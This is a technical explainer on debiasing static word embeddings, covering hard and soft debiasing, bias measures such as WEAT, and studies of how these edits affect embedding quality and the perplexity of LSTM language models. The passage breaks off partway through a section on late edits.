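# Debiasing word embeddings and its cost to language-model quality

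## What is a debiased word embedding, and how is its quality measured?

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from the surrounding words in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Those surrounding words also reflect stereotypes. For example, "nurse" appears in contexts similar to those of "she", so its vector is closer to "she" than to "he", although being a woman is not part of the definition of a nurse. In this field, "bias" usually means such an association between a social group and a word or trait, when the association is not part of the word's definition.

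A debiased word embedding is one that has been edited to remove biased associations. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method, which aims to reduce bias while keeping the embedding useful. Researchers have since disputed how much bias such edits remove and how much usefulness is lost. Both answers depend on the measure used, and the measures often disagree.

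### How a word becomes a vector

The simplest way to get a word vector is to count how often the word occurs near certain other words. In the textbook chapter *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) do this with Wikipedia text, counting occurrences near "pie", "data" and "computer". This gives crude vectors of (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information".

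To compare two of them, multiply the matching entries, add up the results (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths corrects for frequent words having large counts with nearly everything. With the numbers above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". The debiasing formulas below assume that every vector has length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

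Count vectors need one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Google's word2vec and Stanford's GloVe popularized short, dense vectors, which typically have a few hundred entries. Mikolov and Corrado (2013) reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that they learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Both programs produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device.

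The main word2vec method, skip-gram, turns text into a guessing game. Every word starts with random numbers. The program then slides along the text, and when it meets "apricot jam" it treats the pair as a correct answer to the question of which words occur near "apricot". It also draws a few random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to serve as wrong answers. The model's probability that a word with vector c really is a neighbour of the word with vector w is

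P(neighbour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

so a larger dot product means a higher probability. Each training step nudges "apricot" and "jam" together and pushes "apricot" away from "Tolstoy" and "matrix". Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, found that two to five random words per real neighbour suffice on large datasets. Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. Afterwards users add the two together or throw the second away.

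Training can place "nurse" near "she" even if the two words never appear side by side, because it pulls words that occur near the same other words towards the same places. Counting word pairs would therefore be a poor way to look for stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers leave out what they assume. A raw count would make nursing look like a man's job, while the embedding puts "nurse" closer to "woman".

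GloVe starts from a table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argue that meaning shows up best in ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. "Water" and "fashion", which do nothing to separate the two, come out at 1.36 and 0.96. GloVe fits its vectors so that, for a word w and a neighbour c,

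w · c + b(w) + b(c) ≈ log(number of times c occurs near w)

where the two b terms soak up how common each word is. Subtract the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice", and the difference between those two vectors, multiplied by the vector for "solid", gives roughly the logarithm of 8.9. In other words, the difference between two word vectors encodes whatever distinguishes the two words in use.

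Word embeddings can solve analogies by vector arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues showed that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News and found that "man" is to "computer programmer" as "woman" is to "homemaker", which became their paper's title. Their method also builds on this arithmetic. If "she" minus "he" encodes how the use of the two words differs, it may be a direction along which to look for gender in every other word.

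### Where the vectors sit in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its first layer is a table with one vector per token. The model looks up the vectors for the text so far, and its later layers combine them into a single vector for the whole context. It then scores each candidate token by the dot product of this context vector and the token's output vector. Many models use the same table for input and output vectors, so editing it changes the scoring of candidates as well as the input. In the later layers, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Researchers have edited these vectors too, and "representation editing" covers edits at any layer.

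How the table came about makes a large difference to what an edit can do, and there are three cases to keep apart.

Sometimes the vectors come from word2vec or GloVe and stay frozen while the rest of the model trains. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) used their updated GloVe vectors this way in a model that tags the names of people, places and organisations. They say static vectors are still valuable where data or computing power is short and in work on interpretability. Training doesn't change an edit made to frozen vectors, and the later layers learn to use the edited vectors from the start.

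A language model can also start with edited vectors from elsewhere and train them further along with its other parameters. The ordinary training objective doesn't hold the gender component at zero, and the training text probably contains the same associations that produced it, so the component may well return.

Finally, the model can learn its table from scratch, together with all its other layers. Pennington and colleagues trace this design to a neural language model that Yoshua Bengio's group published in 2003, and today's large language models follow it. Since there is no finished table to edit before training begins, a developer can add a penalty on gender information during training or change the training text. Counterfactual data augmentation, for example, adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. The developer can also edit the table after training, but by then every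 later layer has adjusted to the old numbers. Editing at that stage would probably do the most damage, and results from frozen vectors need checking before anyone applies them to this case.

### Hard debiasing, step by step

The 2016 method, hard debiasing, begins by finding the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten defining pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. If language were tidy, the ten differences would all be parallel. They are not, partly because words have stray uses ("oh man!", "to man the station"). So the method centres each pair on its own average μ and collects the spread of all the pairs in one matrix,

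C = Σ over pairs Σ over words w in the pair (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ / 2

and takes the direction in which that spread is greatest. This is the first principal component, a vector g of length 1. In the Google News vectors this single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. For race or religion, or if one direction seems too few, the same algebra works with several directions at once.

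The second step, neutralising, applies to every word that ought to be gender-neutral. Subtract the part of the vector that lies along g, and stretch what remains back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Someone has to decide which words should be gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 words in a vocabulary of 26,377 that are gendered by definition, and treated all the others as neutral. They concede that the choice is partly subjective ("beard" and "rabbi" are awkward cases). It also means that the edit applies to more than 99 percent of the vocabulary, most of which has no stereotype attached.

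The third step, equalising, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". These keep their gender, but they can differ in other ways as well. "Babysit" lies much closer to "grandmother", and not only because of g. For each pair, take the average μ, remove its gender part to get ν = μ − (μ·g)g, and put the two words symmetrically on either side of it:

w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

After that, any neutralised word is exactly as far from one member of the pair as from the other.

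A toy example in three dimensions illustrates this. Let the first axis be gender, with positive values towards "she", and let "nurse" be (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), which has length 1. Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.60, 0.64), which has length 0.877, and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0, 0.684, 0.730). Let "hospital" be (0, 0.60, 0.80), which has no gender component. Its similarity to "nurse" was 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.87 before the edit and is 0.99 after it. The edit was meant only to remove gender, but it also raised this similarity because rescaling enlarged the other two components of "nurse".

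Add "grandmother" at (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) and "grandfather" at (−0.28, 0.96, 0). Equalising moves them to about (0.55, 0.80, 0.24) and (−0.55, 0.80, 0.24).

| Similarity of "nurse" to | Original | After neutralising | After equalising too |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| grandmother | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| grandfather | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neutralising alone only narrows the gap between "grandmother" and "grandfather". Equalising closes it by removing every difference between the two words except gender.

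The toy example exaggerates the side effect because its gender component of 0.48 is very large. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average component of 0.08 among 327 occupations. For a word with that component, rescaling raises its similarity to an ungendered word by about a third of one percent. The change should be slight for most words, but experiments are needed to find out whether thousands of slight changes add up to anything.

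The same paper has a formula for how much of a similarity is due to gender:

β(w, v) = (w·v − w′·v′) / (w·v)

where w′ and v′ are the neutralised vectors. For "softball" and "receptionist" β was 67 percent, so most of that odd closeness came from the female associations of both words. For the toy "nurse" and "hospital" it is about −14 percent, the minus sign meaning that gender had been holding the two apart.

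### Soft debiasing

Equalising has a price that its inventors saw at once. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation and never "grandmother" one, and a language model ought to find the first phrase likelier. Forcing the two words into mirror images destroys that distinction. Their alternative, soft debiasing, skips the last two steps and looks for one transformation T, applied to all the vectors, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

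‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N the gender-neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in similarity between every pair of words, and the second adds up the gender component left in the neutral words. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At zero, it is best to leave the embedding unchanged, and at very high values the neutral words lose their gender component completely, as in neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2, but the right value depends on how much distortion a user will accept for a given amount of bias removed and can't be derived mathematically.

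### Measures of bias

The most direct measure uses g itself. Direct bias is the average, over the words that should be neutral, of the absolute cosine between the word and the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the occupations in the Google News vectors score the 0.08 mentioned above. With c = 0, any overlap with g, however small, counts as full bias. Direct bias is a weak test of hard debiasing, which deletes the component along g and so brings the score to zero by construction. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the associations are gone from the rest of the vector.

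An independent check came the same year from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, copies a psychological test that times how quickly people pair up concepts. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, technical and caring occupations), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female terms). The association of one word w is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

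s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The WEAT effect size can be at most 2.0. The p-value is the share of random reshuffles of the target words into two equal sets that give a larger difference than the real sets. On GloVe vectors, the effect size was 1.50 for flowers against insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. It was 1.81 for male against female names, with career and family words, where the human test had given 0.72. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against directly comparing those last two numbers, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people.

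The WEAT effect size, d, can also stay the same when every word's gender association shrinks. Suppose "engineer" and "programmer" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with male terms, and "nurse" and "librarian" have −0.08 and −0.04. The means differ by 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.073, so d is 1.92. If all four associations shrink to a tenth, the difference in means and the standard deviation shrink equally, and d is still 1.92. An edit that removed nine tenths of the gender component from every word could therefore cut direct bias by nine tenths and hardly change the WEAT effect size. One paper could report that edit as a success and another as a failure, without either making a calculation error.

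### Measures of quality

The usual tests of an embedding on its own are analogies (the share of puzzles like the Madrid one that the vectors solve) and word similarity (how well the cosines agree with human ratings of the same word pairs). Both are quick to run, but neither reliably predicts how well the vectors will perform in an application, or "downstream task". In a comparison by Carlson and colleagues that involved no debiasing, their 300-dimensional vectors from a large, recent web corpus did worse than the 2014 GloVe vectors on SimLex-999, a standard similarity test (a correlation of 0.270 against 0.371), but better at tagging names in news articles from 2023 (86.2 against 84.5). Debiasing can therefore leave an embedding's similarity scores intact but make it perform worse in an application, or lower the scores without hurting performance in the application.

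For a language model the standard measure is perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts a text it has not seen. It is the inverse of the probability the model gives to the whole text, scaled to a single token:

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate it with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, the number of equally likely options at each step. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and its perplexity is 1.89.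 On newspaper text, a model that uses only the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109, and one that ignores context had a perplexity of 962.

Jurafsky and Martin write that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. It is therefore fair to compare one model's perplexity before and after an edit, but usually not to compare perplexities from different papers. They also caution that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task, although the two tend to go together.

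Perplexity has two limitations as a measure of debiased models. First, it is an average over all tokens, and gendered words are a small part of most texts. Halving the probability of one token in every hundred, with the rest unchanged, would raise a perplexity of 109 only to about 109.8, even if those tokens mattered most to a reader. Second, perplexity takes the test text as the standard of correctness. Where that text follows a stereotype, a model that no longer does so will predict it less well, and the resulting rise in perplexity will look like a loss of quality.

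## What does debiasing take out of the word vectors, and what does it leave?

The first evidence for hard debiasing came from analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the Google News vectors for word pairs that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". They scored each pair x and y by the cosine between (she − he) and (x − y), and ignored pairs more than a distance of 1 apart because such words are too unrelated to make a sensible analogy. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. Before debiasing, at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, or 19 percent, including "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon". After hard debiasing, the share fell to 6 percent. The edited vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician", where the originals had given "nurse". Harmless pairs such as "ovarian cancer–prostate cancer"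 remained, and the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

Debiasing hardly changed the quality of the word vectors. On two word-similarity tests, the score went from 62.3 to 62.4 (RG) and from 54.5 to 54.1 (WS). On MSR, an analogy test, it stayed at 57.0.

### What the quality tests can miss

Those scores rule out wholesale damage to the embedding, but they are much weaker evidence about gendered words, which carry little weight in the tests. RG and WS each reduce a whole list to one number. The MSR test consists of 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", and gender has no bearing on the answers. None of the three tests measures which of two phrases is likelier, so none could detect the loss of the special meaning of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which the inventors of equalising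 expected it to destroy.

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) found that hard debiasing made word vectors worse at analogies between family words, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The Google analogy test has 506 of these among its 19,544 questions. A debiased embedding should still answer them correctly, since the answers depend on definitions, not stereotypes. After hard debiasing, the error rate on these questions rose from 9.3 to 27.1 percent for vectors learned from newswire text, and from 8.7 to 18.8 percent for vectors learned from Wikipedia. These figures are for the best variant they tried.

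The newswire result amounts to about 90 extra mistakes, which would lower the score on the whole Google test by less than half a point. The loss did not show up on SimLex-999, the similarity test, where the newswire vectors scored 0.385 with no edit and 0.386 and 0.395 after two versions of hard debiasing.

The list of protected words is a likely cause of the problem, since hard debiasing neutralises any gendered word missing from it. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested a version that neutralises every word, including those on the list. It scored 78.6 percent on the Google test's questions about meaning, compared with 80.3 for ordinary hard debiasing and 80.5 for the unedited GloVe vectors.

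### The groups that survive

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that stereotypes could also link neutral words to each other. To look for such links, they ranked occupations along the difference between the vectors for "softball" and "football". Before the edit, the five occupations closest to the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterward, infielder and major leaguer had moved up and receptionist and waitress had dropped out, but bookkeeper remained, in fourth place. They called the change promising but acknowledged that they had no ground truth for how much of an occupation's closeness to "softball" comes from gender.

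Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, systematically tested whether debiasing removes bias and concluded that it mostly hides it. They examined hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe, which is trained from scratch with a loss that pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, so that a user can cut it off. They used the vectors without debiasing to identify which words were biased and in which direction, set aside words that are gendered by definition, and then looked for traces of that bias in the debiased vectors.

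The clustering test used the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words. The k-means algorithm split their 1,000 vectors into two groups using only the distances between them. The score was the percentage of words whose group matched their bias before debiasing. Chance would give about 50 percent.

The neighbour test measures the share of a word's nearest neighbours that were male-biased before debiasing, and correlates this share with the word's own original bias. It was also run on a list of occupations. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it's still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

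Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly biased words to predict each word's original direction of bias from its edited vector, and tested it on another 4,000.

| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching the old bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Old bias and neighbours, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
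| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They also reran three WEAT comparisons using male and female first names instead of words like "he" and "girl", which the edits handle well. The associations of names with career versus family, maths versus arts, and science versus arts all remained statistically significant in both embeddings, though science versus arts was only just significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.0467).

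Gonen and Goldberg consider stereotyped analogies a curiosity and worry instead about programs that screen résumés. Such a program may never see an applicant's gender, yet it can learn from past hiring decisions to prefer some implicitly gendered words to others. The edited vectors still contain ample information for this, since a classifier can use them to predict a word's original gender bias with 89 percent accuracy.

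The percentages overstate how much stereotype is left. The words at the extreme female end of the list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those at the male end included "rookie" and "training camp". Any usable embedding will keep "bra" and "breastfeeding" fairly close together, so a clustering score of 50 percent may not even be desirable. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly point out that "engineer" and "car" are each stereotypically linked with men, but that the link between the two words probably has little to do with gender. The tests measure how easily someone can recover the old gender label from stereotypes and legitimate topics alike. That is still what matters for the résumé program, because a legitimate topic can stand in for gender just as well as a stereotype can.

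### Why deleting one direction isn't enough

The arithmetic makes the result unsurprising. Take two occupations, each with the average gender component of 0.08, and suppose that their cosine is 0.5. The gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of this. Once hard debiasing has subtracted that amount and rescaled the vectors, the cosine is

(0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064) = 0.497

Even with components of 0.3, which would be very large, it would still be 0.45. The edit changes the distance from "nurse" to "she" but barely changes the distance from "nurse" to "receptionist".

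Those two words are close because they occur in similar contexts, many of which are more common in text about women. The vector encodes each of these patterns separately, outside the gender direction. In Gonen and Goldberg's account, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Hard debiasing is still a common basis for new work, and *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) adds a setting for how much of the gender component to remove. Such a setting can limit the side effects of debiasing, but even at its maximum it can remove little of the associations encoded elsewhere in the vector.

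There is a theorem in the method's favour. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that deleting gender directions can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. They count a word w as unbiased with respect to a pair, say "man" and "woman", if its co-occurrence statistic is the same with both. Word2vec and GloVe in effect approximate that statistic by the product of w with the other word's neighbour vector c, so w is unbiased when

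w · (c(man) − c(woman)) = 0

If the neighbour vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant, this condition is the same as w · (man − woman) = 0, and removing the direction man − woman from w satisfies it.

The proof holds only under conditions that hard debiasing doesn't meet. The embedding must reproduce the co-occurrence table without error, and the user must not rescale the vectors to length 1 beforehand. The user must also delete every direction that the listed pairs span, whereas the 2016 method deletes only their first principal component. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the listed pairs. An edit based on "man" and "woman" guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman", which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest is one reason words still cluster by gender.

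The guarantee also allows clusters for a more basic reason. In a corpus where "nurse" appears equally often near "man" and "woman", it can still appear far more often near "receptionist" and "caregiver" than near "surgeon". That corpus is unbiased by the theorem's definition, but an embedding trained on it would still group "nurse" with "receptionist" and "caregiver".

### What happens when more directions go

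If one direction is too few, the obvious remedy is to delete more. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, did so on GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding. The first principal component of the differences between gendered pairs accounted for about 48 percent of their variance, the first five for nearly 80 percent and the first ten for over 93 percent. (This variance describes how pairs such as he–she differ. It doesn't mean that the first component holds 48 percent of the stereotypes in the vocabulary.)

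In all three embeddings, deleting the first component brought direct bias close to zero, and deleting others barely changed it. WEAT fell more slowly and sometimes rose again after a further deletion. When Kresin and colleagues deleted components individually instead of cumulatively, no single deletion changed WEAT much. They infer that the associations behind WEAT are spread over many dimensions.

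That is probably right, given the clustering results, though WEAT is an unreliable way to show it. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female than "curtain" when they were "man" and "woman". Some of the irregularity may therefore come from the word lists.

Each further deletion also moved the vectors further from where they had been, and the overlap between a word's old and new neighbours declined overall. The movement is a mathematical certainty, since the squared distance that a vector moves is the sum of its squared components along the deleted directions:

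‖v − v′‖² = (v·u₁)² + (v·u₂)² + … + (v·u_k)²

The loss of neighbours is more informative, because it means that words have moved relative to each other. But Kresin and colleagues plotted their measures on normalised scales and ran no similarity, analogy or application tests. Their study shows that deleting more does more damage to the vectors, but not whether the damage would matter to a user.

### Later methods that target the groups

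Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg themselves, gave the most thorough reply in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns which directions to delete. It trains a linear classifier to tell formerly male-biased words from formerly female-biased ones, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, then repeats the process with a new classifier on what is left. Deleting learned directions was far more effective than deleting hand-picked ones. After ten hand-picked directions (differences between gendered pairs) were deleted, a linear classifier could still recover the old bias with 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 54.4 percent for ten learned directions.

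After 35 rounds of debiasing on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying words' original gender bias fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. When k-means split the whole set of words into two clusters, the score for how closely they matched gender fell from 100 to 0.31 percent. However, a small neural network, which can use non-linear patterns, still recovered the original bias with 85.0 percent accuracy. Small neighbourhoods of related words also largely survived, with the neighbour correlation for occupations falling only from 0.852 to 0.734.

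Debiasing raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.373 to 0.489, even though it destroyed information. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising and guessed that the vectors had contained a large gender component that plays no part in human judgements of similarity. First names also lost their usual neighbours. The nearest words to "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james" before debiasing, and the nearest was "pattinson" afterwards.

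In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted 35 randomly chosen directions from the original vectors, and the SimLex-999 score still rose to 0.447 on average. Most of the improvement after debiasing therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions. Similarity scores can stay steady or even improve when an edit removes information, which undermines the usual reading of these scores in this literature, including the steady RG and WS scores of 2016.

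They also showed that most of INLP's deletions were unnecessary for its stated purpose. Their own method deletes one direction, the difference between the average female-biased vector and the average male-biased vector. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, which took INLP 14 rounds. It also did much less collateral damage. Among the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, 8 of 120 changed, compared with 43 under INLP. For 22 first names, 24 of 66 neighbours changed, compared with 56 under INLP. But the neural network still recovered the old bias with 81.6 percent accuracy, so choosing a better direction reduces the damage more than it reduces the remaining bias.

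Wang and colleagues attributed the bias that remains after hard debiasing to word frequency, which can distort the estimate of the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus, the length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 percent, while that between "man" and "woman" changed by 1.8 percent. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first removes a direction that they attribute to frequency and then applies hard debiasing. On 500 male-biased and 500 female-biased words, it reduced clustering accuracy on GloVe from 100 to 55.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for hard debiasing alone. On word2vec, accuracy fell from 99.3 to 52.3 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for hard debiasing alone.

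These numbers are low, but Wang and colleagues chose which direction to delete by trying candidates and keeping the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy on the 1,000 most biased words, so a low score on that measure is expected. They did not use the WEAT effect size for career and family to make this choice. On GloVe, that effect size was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after the new method. The effect on quality was mixed. The overall Google analogy score fell from 70.8 to 70.4, and the changes on four tests of sorting words into categories ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 4.5.

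Wang and colleagues' baseline, hard-debiased word2vec, had a clustering accuracy of 74.3 percent, compared with 92.5 percent in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment. Wang and colleagues skipped the rescaling to length 1, which may explain part of the difference, but the cause can't be determined from either paper.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, targeted words' neighbourhoods directly. For each neutral word, their method searches for a new vector that is far from neighbours with a strongly gendered link to the word, stays close to the original vector, and has almost no component along the gender direction. It did at least 42 percent better than earlier methods on their own measure of gendered closeness. However, that measure identifies gendered links by how much a similarity changes when the gender direction is removed (the β of the 2016 paper),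 so, like hard debiasing, it misses links that don't depend on that direction.

Retraining the vectors can remove more bias than projection, because it lets words move relative to each other in ways that no single projection allows. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict each word's gender component from its vector. Clustering accuracy fell from 99.4 to 66 percent, compared with 88.9 percent after projection, and the neighbour correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.431. But the corpus was Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, and Kenna didn't test how retraining affected the vectors' quality.

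Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed the text of full-sized corpora before training, swapping first names as well as gendered words. This reduced the match between word clusters and gender by 58 percent on newswire text and 39 percent on Wikipedia, without harming performance on the family analogies. But a classifier trained on the Wikipedia vectors could still recover the original bias of 88.9 percent of the words.

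## What happens to a language model when its word embeddings are debiased?

Tests on isolated word vectors can't show what debiasing does to a language model, because the model's other layers use the vectors in ways that similarity and analogy scores don't measure. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups debiased the embeddings of actual language models. Perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128 in one experiment, by less than 3 percent in another, and not at all in the third. One obvious difference is that the embeddings were edited after training in the first case, during training in the second, and before training in the third.

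All three groups used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent model. Recurrent models were the standard design before transformers. They read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it in a vector called the hidden state. LSTMs also have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old information carries over to the next word.

### Debiasing a finished model

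In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The model learned its word embeddings from scratch, and after training they debiased the embeddings with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. For comparison, they trained the same model with counterfactual data augmentation, or word swapping. One version swapped every gendered word on a list, and a grammatical version made some exceptions.

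Their measure of bias uses prompts such as "He is a" and "She is a", and compares how likely the model thinks each occupation is as the next word. In one of their examples, the log probability of "doctor" was −9.72 after "he" and −9.77 after "she", a difference of 0.05. The full score is

bias = mean over occupations of | mean over prompts of (ln P(occupation | male prompt) − ln P(occupation | female prompt)) |

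The pronoun is part of the prompt, so it doesn't matter that "he" is more common than "she" in the training text. The untreated model scored 0.054, meaning an occupation was typically about 5.5 percent more likely after one pronoun than the other.

| Treatment | Perplexity | Change in loss per token | Occupation bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.39 | | 0.054 | |
| Embeddings debiased after training | 1,128.15 | +2.60 | 0.015 | −72% |
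| Every listed word swapped in the text | 83.63 | +0.003 | 0.008 | −85% |
| Grammatical swapping | 84.03 | +0.008 | 0.029 | −46% |

Debiasing the embeddings raised the loss per token (the natural logarithm of the perplexity) from 4.42 to 7.03 nats. On geometric average, the edited model gave the correct next token less than a thirteenth of the probability it had given before.

Worse predictions of gendered words can't explain an increase in loss that large. If only one token in twenty had been affected, the loss on each of those tokens would have risen by 52 nats, and its probability would have shrunk by a factor of more than 10²². The model must have become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing stereotypes can't explain the increase either, since swapping every listed word removed more of the measured bias and raised the loss by 0.003 nats.

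Even the 72 percent reduction in bias is doubtful, because some of it is probably due to damage to the model. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the prompt would give "doctor" the same probability after "he" as after "she", and so would score zero for bias. The edited model may have been close to that state. (The context-free model in Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper example had a perplexity of 962, though the comparison is rough because the vocabularies differ.)

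The comparison favours word swapping a little, because the prompts differ by exactly the kind of swap that the extra training sentences contain. Lu and colleagues expected the simple version to remove nearly all of the bias for that reason. They attributed its slightly better perplexity than the grammatical version to chance, because only about 7,579 of the 36,718 training sentences contained a gendered word. Both points are minor compared with the 1,045-point rise in perplexity.

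### Why the later layers can't use the new vectors

Lu and colleagues attribute the damage to the later layers, which had adapted too closely to the final state of the embedding table. Suppose, for example, that the next layer identifies occupations by adding two coordinates of a word's vector, which are 0.6 and 0.4 for every occupation, and that the rest of the model relies on the total being 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero after training reduces the total to 0.4 and makes every later calculation wrong. If the first coordinate had been zero from the start of training, the layer would have learned to multiply the second by 2.5, and the total would still be 1. The vectors contain the same information in both cases, but the rest of the model could adjust to the zero only in the second.

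This is surely part of the explanation, but the deleted part of each vector seems too small to make perplexity thirteen times higher by itself. For occupations in the Google News vectors, the average gender component is 0.08, which accounts for only 0.64 percent of the squared length.

Rescaling the vectors to length 1 may have done more harm than the deletion. The software library Responsibly, which implements hard debiasing, warns users that every vector in the embedding is rescaled. Rescaling doesn't affect the cosines between vectors, but an LSTM multiplies each vector by learned weights, so length strongly affects the result.

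For example, suppose a word's vector has length 5 and contributes 4 to the sum that controls a gate. If we ignore the gate's other inputs, the gate's value is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. After rescaling to length 1, the contribution is 0.8 and the gate's value is 0.69. Over ten such words, the share of old information retained would fall from 83 percent to about 2 percent, although the vectors still point in the same directions. Lu and colleagues don't report whether they kept the rescaling step, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain why other late edits have done so much less damage.

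### Late edits that did little damage

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, also edited the embedding table of an LSTM after training it for 40 passes over about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They used Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection, which deletes learned gender directions one at a time without rescaling the vectors. Perplexity changed very little over the first three deletions, but it began to worsen at the fourth and kept getting worse.

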